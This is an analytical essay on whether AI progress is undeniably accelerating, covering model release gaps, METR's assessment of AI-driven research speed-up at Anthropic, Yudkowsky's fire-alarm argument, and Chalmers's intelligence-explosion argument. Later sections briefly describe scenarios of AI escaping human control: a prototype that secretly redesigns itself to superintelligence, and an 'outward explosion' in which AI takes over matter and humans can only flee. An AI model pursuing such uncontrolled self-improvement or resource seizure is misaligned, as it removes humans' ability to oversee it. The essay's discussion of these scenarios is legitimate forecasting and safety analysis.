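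The gaps between Anthropic's model releases shrank from 444 days to 186 and then 73, each about 0.4 times the one before, but the next gap was 70 days. The first three gaps look like the start of a finite-time singularity because, if they had kept shrinking by the same factor, the next three would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models by the end of March 2026.

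Epoch's table of release dates makes it possible to recompute the gaps. It gives 448 days instead of 444 for the longest one, probably because it uses a slightly earlier date for Claude 3 Opus. The 186 days leave out Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025. The pattern depends heavily on which models count:

| Anthropic models counted, up to July 2026 | Days between releases |
|---|---|
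| Opus models without Opus 4.1 | 448, 186, 73, 70, 42, 57 |
| All Opus models | 448, 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 |
| Only Opus models with a new whole number (3, 4 and 5) | 448, 428 |
| Every model that beat Anthropic's previous best score on Epoch's index | 112, 124, 125, 87, 75, 55, 56, 73, 70, 42, 12 |

Including Opus 4.1 turns a gradual decline into one large drop followed by a much smaller one. Leaving it out as a minor version is hard to justify, because it scored 1.4 points higher than Opus 4 on Epoch's index, while Opus 4.7, which the usual count includes, scored only 1 point higher than Opus 4.6. If only whole version numbers count, the gap hardly changed.

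The last row of the table is the fairest comparison because it doesn't depend on model names. In the 448 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released three better models under the name Sonnet. With those included, the gaps between releases roughly halved, from about four months in 2024 to about two months since the middle of 2025. That is a real increase in frequency, but far smaller than a fall from 444 days to 60.

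The gaps between OpenAI's GPT releases also fell sharply and then showed no clear trend. Not counting GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4.1, GPT-4o came 426 days after GPT-4, and the later gaps up to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 were 290, 161, 98, 28, 56, 28, 49 and 77 days. The most recent gap was the longest since November 2025. This count also omits o1 and o3, which were not called GPT but set records on Epoch's index. The wait between whole version numbers fell from 877 days (GPT-4 to GPT-5) to 392 (GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra). As Shivam noted, version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

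Even a perfect count of releases would not measure progress. Suppose the best models improve by 15 points a year. If that gain is split evenly among four releases, each adds 3.75 points, and if it is split among twelve, each adds 1.25. People would hear about new models three times as often with twelve releases, but progress would be no faster.

Something similar, though much milder, happened at the top of Epoch's index, where records became more frequent while the pace of progress stayed about the same. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 17 models set a new record: six in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026. In the first half of this sequence, up to OpenAI's o3-pro in June 2025, a new record came every 58 days on average and added 2.6 points, a pace of about 16 points a year. In the second half, one came every 46 days and added 1.9 points,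 or about 15 points a year.

Some of these records may not reflect real improvements. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but its score is uncertain by more than a point in either direction. Releasing more models also creates more chances for one to set a record by luck.

More frequent releases can also distort measurements of progress. With four evenly spaced releases a year, the newest public model is on average a month and a half old, and with twelve it is half a month old. A company that switches from four to twelve therefore brings the public one month closer to its latest work. If progress runs at 15 points a year, this adds a one-off gain of 1.25 points, which someone measuring progress during the switch could mistake for an acceleration. Epoch considered this problem in its April analysis by using filled-in values between releases as well as the releases themselves, and its main conclusions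 stayed the same. The 2024 speed-up is therefore probably not just a result of more frequent releases.

### When companies hold models back

Release counts can also miss progress. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers that an unreleased model had written. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they address more than 370 open problems. A release count would not include these papers, although they were stronger evidence of new capability than many product launches. It would also omit GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had built. OpenAI abandoned that model's planned rollout over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

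Release delays can make steady progress look uneven. If a company improves its models by 15 points a year but releases nothing for six months, the public sees no progress and then a leap of 7.5 points. An observer could report a slowdown and then an acceleration, even though the models improved at a constant rate.

The most important case is Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how fast the company was improving its models, and presented its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI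 in its own research. The data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, which a count of releases would exclude.

If METR is right, Anthropic's progress sped up about a year and a half after Epoch's index did. Two speed-ups so close together would be better evidence of continuing acceleration than one. But the size of the second is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

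Including unreleased models also affects the result. Anthropic had published an earlier estimate, 1.7 times, with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi wrote that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos.

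Epoch's public scores partly support him. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. It then rose 1.3 times as fast until Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. If the period is extended by 12 days to include the release of Claude Fable 5, the score rose 1.7 times as fast, so this one model accounts for more than half of the apparent speed-up.

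The best score from any company rose at about the same pace throughout, so some of the speed-up in Anthropic's public models came from catching up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 3 points behind GPT-5 when Anthropic released it, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead less than nine months later. A company's progress can speed up for a while because it started behind, even if the frontier moves no faster.

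Outsiders cannot check most of the remaining evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. The public index will provide a partial test if Anthropic releases the models that METR saw. If the frontier has sped up as much as METR estimates Anthropic has, the best public score should start to rise by well over 20 points a year. If it keeps rising by about 15 points a year, either the speed-up did not extend beyond Anthropic or the best models are still not public.

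## What "undeniable" requires

The evidence up to late 2026 leaves room for honest disagreement. Someone can accept that AI progress became faster in 2024 and still doubt that it keeps getting faster. The perceptual definition therefore depends heavily on its third condition, that the acceleration is undeniable. People can take that word in at least four ways:

- No informed person could reasonably deny the acceleration.
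- Nearly all experts accept it.
- Most of the public accepts it.
- It is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

Whether someone could reasonably deny the acceleration depends on the strength of the evidence. The other three readings depend on what people believe, and beliefs can lag behind the evidence or run ahead of it.

### How the reading changes the start date

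Suppose AI progress starts to accelerate in January 2030 and stops accelerating at the end of 2034. The evidence takes a year to become conclusive. Nearly all experts accept it a year after that, most of the public follows 18 months later, and the acceleration becomes common knowledge two years after that.

| Reading of "undeniable" | Start of the singularity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| No informed person could reasonably deny it | January 2031 | 4 years |
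| Nearly all experts accept it | January 2032 | 3 years |
| Most of the public accepts it | July 2033 | 18 months |
| It is common knowledge | Never | None |

The entry in the last row is "never" because the acceleration becomes common knowledge only in July 2035, after it has ended. Under the perceptual definition, an acceleration that ends before people recognise it is not a singularity, however fast AI improves.

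The readings need not come in this order. If a popular product had convinced most people in mid-2030, before the evidence was conclusive, the public would have accepted the acceleration first.

Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how long it takes for conclusive evidence to accumulate. If the best score had risen smoothly from April 2024 at about 15 points a year, instead of the earlier 8, it would have been less than 2 points above the old trend after three months, which is not much more than the uncertainty in a single score. After a year, it would have been 7 points above. A reasonable person could have denied the speed-up in July 2024, but could hardly have done so in April 2025. Continuing acceleration takes longer to establish because it requires evidence that the pace rose again.

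Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their careers. Sixty-seven percent said the second half, and 10 percent said the first. The acceleration would have passed a test requiring a simple majority of experts, but two-thirds is not "nearly all". The median career was six years, so most respondents were comparing a few recent years with the few before.

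A public poll would also need a direct question about acceleration, because people can think AI is moving too fast, or worry a lot about it, without thinking it is speeding up.

Common knowledge is the most demanding of the four readings. Suppose all ten members of a committee have privately concluded that AI progress is accelerating, but each expects the other nine to laugh at the idea. They all know it, but it doesn't become common knowledge until the chair says it aloud and everyone nods. On this reading, a single remark could start the singularity, even if nobody learns anything new about AI from it.

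The third condition requires that people who look at AI *can* plainly see the acceleration, which best fits the reading about reasonable denial. On that reading, agreement among experts is good evidence that the condition holds, but it is not the condition itself. In the case of the divided experts, whether the acceleration is undeniable would depend on why half of them deny it. It is deniable if they have good reasons, but their denial counts for little if they have not looked at the data.

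### The heap paradox

None of these readings gives a precise date, because "undeniable" is vague. A vague word has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly doesn't. The standard illustration is an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap still leaves a heap. If both claims are true, then after 9,999 grains are taken away one by one, the single grain left is still a heap.

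The same reasoning applies to acceleration. If the acceleration of AI progress is not undeniable today, one more day of data seems unable to make it undeniable. Repeating this step 3,650 times implies that nothing in the next ten years could make it undeniable. That is absurd, so the step must fail somewhere, even though nobody can identify the day when it does.

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Some think there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. Others think truth comes in degrees, so each step is very slightly less than true and the errors add up. A third group counts a statement as true only if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line.

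The third approach explains what "undeniably" adds to "accelerating". Suppose reasonable people could date the start of an acceleration anywhere from March 2030 to February 2031. In September 2030, they would disagree about whether it had begun, so it would still be deniable. It would become undeniable in February 2031, once the last reasonable date had passed. "Undeniably" covers only the clear cases, so people who wait for it will always declare the phase later than the acceleration began, but they will raise fewer false alarms.

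Requiring the acceleration to be undeniable can also make the phase end earlier, because people can reasonably doubt a fading acceleration before it has completely stopped.

But the border of "undeniable" is vague too, because people can disagree about which dates are reasonable. Setting a percentage of experts makes the border precise, but the percentage is arbitrary. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* uses a threshold of 90 percent of AI researchers, though it counts those who sound worried about AI, not those who see acceleration. Suppose half of all experts accept the acceleration today and the odds that an expert accepts it double every six months. The share then reaches 90 percent after 19 months, 95 percent after about 25 and 99 percent after 40. Two people who agree about every poll could still date the start of the singularity almost two years apart if one uses 90 percent and the other uses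 99.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued in 2017 that the world will never get an unmistakable sign that AGI is near. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People hesitate to react to a possible danger if others might think them foolish.
2. A fire alarm removes this hesitation, because it makes it common knowledge that reacting is acceptable.
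3. People who put off work on the risks of AGI are, in effect, waiting for a similar alarm.
4. Every sign before AGI itself will be open to dispute, so no such alarm need come.
5. People who wait for one will therefore act too late or not at all.

The evidence for the first premise is a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Eight groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky argues that this happens because people hide their concern, see that everyone else looks calm, and take this as a sign that nothing is wrong.

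To support the second premise, he points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. If people hesitated only because they were unsure about the fire, they should hesitate more at an alarm than at smoke. He thinks they hesitate less at an alarm because nobody will laugh at them for leaving.

The fourth premise is the most important here, and Yudkowsky supports it partly with history. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. If leading experts could not foresee these developments, people with average knowledge had little chance. But Yudkowsky chose these cases, and they don't show how often experts were right that something was far away.

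He also argues that AI researchers will get no warning from their own experience. Companies pay them to do what is barely possible, so their work will always feel difficult. Better tools make last year's problems easy, but by then the researchers have moved on to new ones.

At a conference where prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems scored 50 to 60 percent, and he was confident that AI would not reach 80 to 90 percent. Within months, a new result reached about 70 percent, still below his threshold but closer to it.

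Surveys also suggest that many experts lack a settled view. Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would have a 50% chance of matching people at all work. The typical answer was 44 years when the question was about "every task" and 121 years when it was about "all occupations". Readers of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the order of the questions might explain the gap instead. The researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for several specific jobs, and may have felt that the date for all jobs had to be later. The gap persisted in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, though, with corresponding dates of 2047 and 2116.

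One reader compared waiting for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20. If the decisive breakthrough arrives like this, even perfect forecasters will see no sign that it is getting closer.

### Does the argument apply to acceleration?

Yudkowsky says that the smoke "is not going to be a clear and undeniable and absolute sign of fire". This does not rule out the third condition, because he is claiming that nobody will agree AGI is near, whereas the perceptual definition concerns whether AI is speeding up now. A passenger can be certain that a train is accelerating without knowing how far away the next station is. Yudkowsky imagines a flood of impressive papers arriving at an increasing pace, while sceptics continue to insist that nobody knows how to build AGI. In that scenario, the acceleration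 could be undeniable even though people still disagreed about how far away AGI was.

A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quoted the essayist Gwern, who wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether the same event is a warning shot or a minor bug. Acceleration is also a conclusion. People observe releases and test scores, but they need a scale and a comparison period to conclude that progress is accelerating, and someone who wants to deny it can usually find another scale.

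Grace (2021) replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepts, at least tentatively, that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that fire alarms prevent this effect. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then responded readily when someone in a vest told them to leave.

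Grace thinks alarms work mainly in other ways. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, give people a reason to leave that does not depend on their own judgment, and signal that an authority wants them out. She also points out that common knowledge is fragile. If people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that everyone else thinks leaving is acceptable.

She thinks people usually come to take a danger seriously gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, which makes it easier for others to join them. She gives the hole in the ozone layer as an example. A small number of people were worried and investigating before the US National Academy of Sciences supported their hypothesis in 1976, and bans on the responsible chemicals followed. Concern about climate change and early genetic engineering also grew without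 any single alarm that she knows of.

Grace's examples count against reading "undeniable" as common knowledge. If hardly any danger has met that standard, a definition requiring it would rarely apply. Her account fits the other readings better, because the share of people who accept an acceleration can rise gradually without a decisive event.

She also mentions a disagreement about the smoke experiment. Yudkowsky thinks the students suspect a fire but hide it, while Darley and Latané preferred the explanation that people with relaxed companions don't interpret the smoke as dangerous at all. If people react to AI as Yudkowsky describes, many already see an acceleration that they won't mention in public, and an anonymous survey could find it. The survey would find nothing if Darley and Latané's explanation applies, because other people's calm would change what respondents see.

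### Can people notice the phase from inside?

Several writers think people living through a singularity might not notice it, but some give much stronger reasons than others.

Kevin Kelly's reason is that an exponential looks the same from every date on it, which his essay on The Technium illustrates with drawings by Philip Winston. Each time Winston extends the chart by ten years, the stretch that had looked vertical flattens out and a new vertical stretch appears at the end. If capability *X* doubles every *D* years, then

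*X(t + s) = 2^(s/D) · X(t)*

If progress is exponential, waiting *s* years multiplies every value on the curve by the same constant, so rescaling the vertical axis restores the original picture. Nobody can therefore tell from the curve's shape how far along it they are.

Kelly's argument is correct for a pure exponential, but it fails when doubling times shrink. On the hyperbolic curve

*X(t) = k / (T − t)*

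capability doubles whenever half of the time left until *T* has passed, so the doubling time is always half of the time left. An observer who measures a doubling time of two years is four years away from *T*, and one who measures six months is one year away. The curve looks different from every date, and observers can tell those dates apart. Kelly's point is therefore a reason not to count a steady exponential as a singularity. It does not show that people would miss an acceleration in the stricter sense.

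In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked whether anyone inside an intelligence explosion could notice it if everything sped up together. He imagined intelligent programs living in a virtual world. If a faster computer sped up the programs and their surroundings equally, the programs would notice nothing. Only those that could observe the real world would see a difference, because everything outside would seem to slow down.

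This is a good argument about Hutter's virtual world, but people in 2026 are not in the position of its inhabitants. AI has not sped up their brains, their children or the seasons, so they can compare its progress with all of these. Employees of an AI company are slightly closer to that position. If AI doubled the speed of everyone's work there, nobody would seem faster than their colleagues, but they could still see the change by checking the calendar.

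Hutter also suggests that people outside the virtual world would at first notice thinking speed up. They would then have to record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further behind. Eventually they might see only what looks like noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. The phase could therefore end while AI progress was still accelerating, because people could no longer tell that AI was improving.

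Altman expects people to notice progress but get used to it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He gave the example that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He wrote, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". Fortune (2026) referred back to the essay when Altman claimed in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived.

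Habit can hide steady exponential growth in AI capability, but it cannot hide shrinking doubling times unless people also get used to new systems faster. Suppose people compare today's AI with the AI of six months ago, which they have got used to. If capability doubles every 12 months, today's systems always seem 1.4 times as good as what people are used to. If the doubling time falls to four months, they seem 2.8 times as good. If people then adapted in two months instead of six, the figure would fall back to 1.4.

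Altman gives no evidence about how fast people adapt, and he has an interest in describing the arrival of superintelligence as gentle, since his company is trying to build it. He also writes that progress will keep accelerating and that it is one smooth exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". These two claims are consistent only on the looser meaning of acceleration.

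Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was at OpenAI when it started, goes further. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an intelligence explosion has been under way for decades and that AI is "business as usual". He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and could not find it. He argued that because new technologies spread so slowly, their effects average out into the same growth of about 2 percent a year, and he expects the same of AI.

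Patel objected that growth is steady only over the last two or three centuries. By his figures, it rose from nearly zero to 0.02 percent a year around ten thousand years ago, and later to 2 percent. The second rise cut the doubling time of output from about 3,500 years to 35. He thinks AGI could cause another jump in growth because it would be labour itself, as if billions of extra people had joined the workforce. Karpathy answered that computers have replaced human labour before, and that people wrongly imagine a "God in a box" that can suddenly do everything. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* objects that this comes close to denying the premise of AGI.

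Even if Karpathy is right about output, people could still see AI progress accelerate, because output responds late. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Total growth is 2.1 percent in the first year, 2.2 in the second and 2.4 in the third. Few people would notice anything unusual in those figures, but by the seventh year growth is above 7 percent. People who watched AI directly would have noticed the acceleration years before people who watched only the economy.

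The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he told Business Insider that someone who crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, is cut off from the rest of the universe, but to them "everything still seems the same as before".

The comparison works well for a point of no return. Hutter likewise thought that a singularity might already be unavoidable, and that it would be hard to tell whether humanity had passed that point. But being unable to turn back is different from seeing progress speed up. If people cross Bostrom's horizon without noticing anything, that moment is not the start of the singularity under the perceptual definition. The phase could begin years earlier or later.

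Altman and Kurzweil also use the event horizon, but to mean different things. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was already past it, meaning that the takeoff had started. Kurzweil, in his reply to Kelly, used it to describe how hard it is to see into the future from outside. Someone who agrees that humanity has crossed "the event horizon" may therefore be agreeing to any of three claims, none of which is that people can see AI speeding up.

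### How badly people judge growth

Experiments on how people extrapolate numbers give a firmer reason to expect people to recognise acceleration late. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series, shown as numbers or graphs, by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers. Wagenaar and Timmers's 1978 follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, states its result in its title.

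In 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans tended to think the coronavirus spread linearly, but that warning them about this mistake raised their estimates of its growth. The bias may therefore be easier to correct when people are thinking about a real process that matters to them.

These experiments tested how well people predict growth, not how well they notice it while it is happening. Someone who badly underestimates how much AI will improve over the next year may still see the improvement clearly once it has happened. The bias therefore better explains why people fail to prepare than why they would deny an acceleration they have lived through.

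Experts may underestimate growth too. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by a date 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, so progress had evidently surprised many of them. Unbiased forecasters also get surprised, but it should happen about equally often in both directions, so one such revision doesn't prove a bias.

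People also tend to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Enthusiasts complain that this is moving the goalposts, but Yudkowsky partly defends it because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires. The impressive tasks that AI masters first will therefore be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI progress, but also that a program could play superb chess without much general ability.

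This reasoning is sound for a single task, but it can mislead people who apply it to many. Suppose everyone believes that each of a hundred tasks requires 100 units of ability, but the actual requirements are spread evenly from 1 to 200. When AI reaches 100 units, it can do half of the tasks, all of them no harder than people had thought and most of them much easier. Someone could dismiss each of these fifty successes as "easier than it looked" and almost always be right. But the rate at which AI masters new tasks is evidence of progress, even when no single success is.

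### Seeing acceleration that is not there

Underestimating exponential growth can also lead people to perceive an acceleration where there is none. Suppose AI can complete tasks of 1, 2 and then 4 hours in successive years, and someone predicts each year's figure by adding the previous year's gain. They expect 6 hours and get 8, then expect 12 and get 16, then expect 24 and get 32. Their predictions fall short by 2, 4 and then 8 hours. They could easily conclude that progress keeps speeding up, although the doubling time never changed.

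People may also react to what they expect AI to do. In early 2026, Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, pointed out that employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025 and cited AI for more than 55,000 of them. He also cited a Harvard Business Review finding that companies were making cuts because of AI's potential, not its performance. An observer who used such layoffs to measure AI progress would be measuring managers' expectations.

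Pedersen then looked, half in jest, for a date on which AI progress would become infinite. He collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge
- the amount of AI-generated text that a dollar buys
- the gaps between major releases
- the share of code that AI writes, according to figures for the coding assistant Copilot
- the number of AI papers about "emergence", the appearance of new and unexpected abilities in AI systems, over the previous twelve months

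He fitted a hyperbola, *y = k/(T − t) + c*, to each series, where *T* is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. He tried many values of *T* and measured the fit for each. As *T* moves further into the future, the hyperbola flattens into a straight line. If the fit keeps improving as *T* recedes, a straight line describes the series better and there is no sign of a finite date. Only the series on papers about emergence had a best fit at a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. When he left that series out, the best-fitting date moved to the edge of the range he had searched.

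Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while people "are freaking out about it" at an accelerating one. The data are far too thin to support this conclusion, which would otherwise be a perfect example of perceived acceleration without real acceleration. His singularity date depends on only one of five series. If each series had a 10 percent chance of producing a finite date by accident, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one did. The Copilot series has only two data points, so a hyperbola of this kind can fit them perfectly, as Pedersen acknowledges. He corrected three wrong MMLU scores in February 2026, and the date did not change.

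A steady exponential can also produce a finite best-fitting date, so such a date is not good evidence of hyperbolic growth. For example, a series that starts at 1 in year 0 and doubles every year begins 1, 2, 4. The hyperbola *12/(4 − t) − 2* passes exactly through all three points and reaches infinity in year 4, but if the doubling continues, the value that year is 16. Pedersen's curve could therefore be ordinary exponential growth in the number of papers. He also counted papers, not their share of all AI research, so the count would rise as the field grew even if researchers' interest in emergence stayed the same.

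The other half of Pedersen's conclusion, that machines improve at a constant rate, is no better supported. A test score cannot exceed 100 percent, so MMLU scores could never climb towards infinity, however fast AI improved. He also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting the curve. A straight line on that scale represents exponential growth, which many people would call acceleration.

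## Whether godlike AGI is part of the definition

The perceptual definition permits godlike AGI without requiring it. Many people would object that "singularity" means the arrival of such a system.

### What "godlike" adds to "superintelligent"

The phrase "God-like AI" reached a wide audience in April 2023 through *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, a *Financial Times* essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. Hogarth (2023) wrote that a three-letter acronym does not capture the enormity of AGI. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He warned that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding".

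The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had used the word "godlike" much earlier. A 2004 Stanford University page on the future of AI defined his term "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", as a "godlike massively intelligent machine". In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, de Garis predicted that humanity would split bitterly over whether to build artilects. In the book version, he uses "truly godlike" for artificial brains trillions of trillions of trillions of times smarter than human ones.

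These descriptions set very different thresholds:

| Term | Threshold |
|---|---|
| AI, as Chalmers uses it | At least as intelligent as an average human |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human |
| AI++, or superintelligence | At least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse |
| God-like AI (Hogarth) | Superintelligent, autonomous and able to transform the world |
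| Artilect (de Garis) | Trillions of trillions of times above human level |

Even "superintelligence" has no fixed place in this list. Hutter uses it for AI+ and calls AI++ "hyper-intelligent", meaning incomprehensibly more intelligent than humans.

AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. "Godlike" also means that people can neither understand the system nor resist it. A system that answered any scientific question better than any expert, but had no goals of its own and did nothing until asked, would be superintelligent. It would not be godlike in Hogarth's sense, because it would not act on its own.

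People might also be unable to understand a system but still able to resist it. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which computers take over more and more matter. People watching an inward explosion would soon understand nothing of it, but it could leave them alone. In an outward explosion, they would have to compete for resources with something far more intelligent. Hutter thinks they could probably only flee, which would not work for long.

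Some readers of Hogarth's essay on the forum LessWrong disliked the phrase, and one called it sensationalist and an easy target for critics. Another replied that it simply refers to powers people have traditionally associated with gods. But "godlike" can also describe a very narrow ability. Hogarth quotes the Go champion Ke Jie, who said after losing to a DeepMind program that it had become "like a god of Go". That program could only play Go, which is why the definition refers to godlike *AGI*.

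### Four possible worlds

Visible acceleration and superintelligence can occur together or separately:

- **Open explosion (both).** In 2030, AI systems start designing their successors. New generations arrive at ever shorter intervals, and the public can follow their progress. By 2033, the best system far surpasses every human expert.
- **Boom (visible acceleration only).** AI progress speeds up every year from 2030 to 2034. AI takes over most programming and office work, but the best scientists and managers remain better at their jobs. Then progress levels off.
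- **Quiet arrival (superintelligence only).** Public models improve at the usual pace. In 2032, one company's prototype redesigns itself repeatedly and becomes superintelligent before anyone outside the company hears about it.
- **Ordinary progress (neither).** AI improves at a steady pace and is a very useful tool by 2040, but it is not superintelligent.

The main definitions agree about ordinary progress and, eventually, about the open explosion. They disagree about the other two:

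| World | Good's intelligence explosion | Vinge | Kurzweil (2005) | Perceptual definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it transforms human life | Yes |
| Boom | No | No | Only if it transforms human life irreversibly | Yes |
| Quiet arrival | Yes | Yes | Not until it transforms human life | No |
| Ordinary progress | No | No | No | No |

The boom is close to what Vinge called a glut of technical riches, which he did not consider a singularity. But his threshold was superhuman intelligence, which is closer to Chalmers's AI+ than to his AI++. If the best system in the boom slightly surpassed the best humans, Vinge would count the boom as a singularity, even though the system would not be a superintelligence by Chalmers's standard.

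Good's answer about the quiet arrival depends on how the system came about. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years of 2016, but without runaway growth. He thought we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". If superintelligence arrived that way, Good's ultraintelligent machine would exist without the intelligence explosion he predicted.

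### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

Whether a boom would turn into an open explosion depends partly on whether AI that matches people leads to AI that far surpasses them. Chalmers argued in 2010 that it does:

1. There will be human-level AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
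4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and includes disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These are upper limits, which he chose to make the argument easier to defend, and he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half. The philosopher Prinz (2013) nevertheless took these time frames to mean that AI++ would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone then alive.

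**Equivalence.** Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers object that the brain does not work like a computer, or that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers answers that engineers could build machines that use whatever processes the brain uses. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

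The extension premise assumes that people will create human-level AI by a method they can easily improve. Brain emulation, for example, does not qualify, because even a perfect emulation of an average brain would be only as intelligent as that brain. Chalmers thinks machine learning does qualify, because people could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

Walsh objects that learning algorithms have not improved quickly or easily, and that getting better at recognising speech does not make a system better at improving itself. The second point does not affect the extension premise, which allows people to make the improvements. Walsh also notes that the gains from deep learning came largely from more data and bigger networks. This supports Chalmers, since both are ways to extend a method without inventing a better algorithm.

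**Amplification** relies on Good's loop. Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. He suggests that a multiple like this could count as superintelligence.

The most serious objection is that returns may diminish. If a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent, however many generations follow. Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing of importance. This example is weak because one exceptional person's achievement doesn't show what another 10 percent of intelligence would add at each later stage. His better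 point is that gains only have to stay proportional until they reach superintelligence.

Another objection is that research needs more than intelligence. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that building computers and running large training experiments are major inputs to AI progress, so doubling the labour supply does not double research output. For example, if a new generation takes twelve months, six for thinking and six for training runs, researchers who think twice as fast would finish in nine months, and even infinitely fast researchers would need six.

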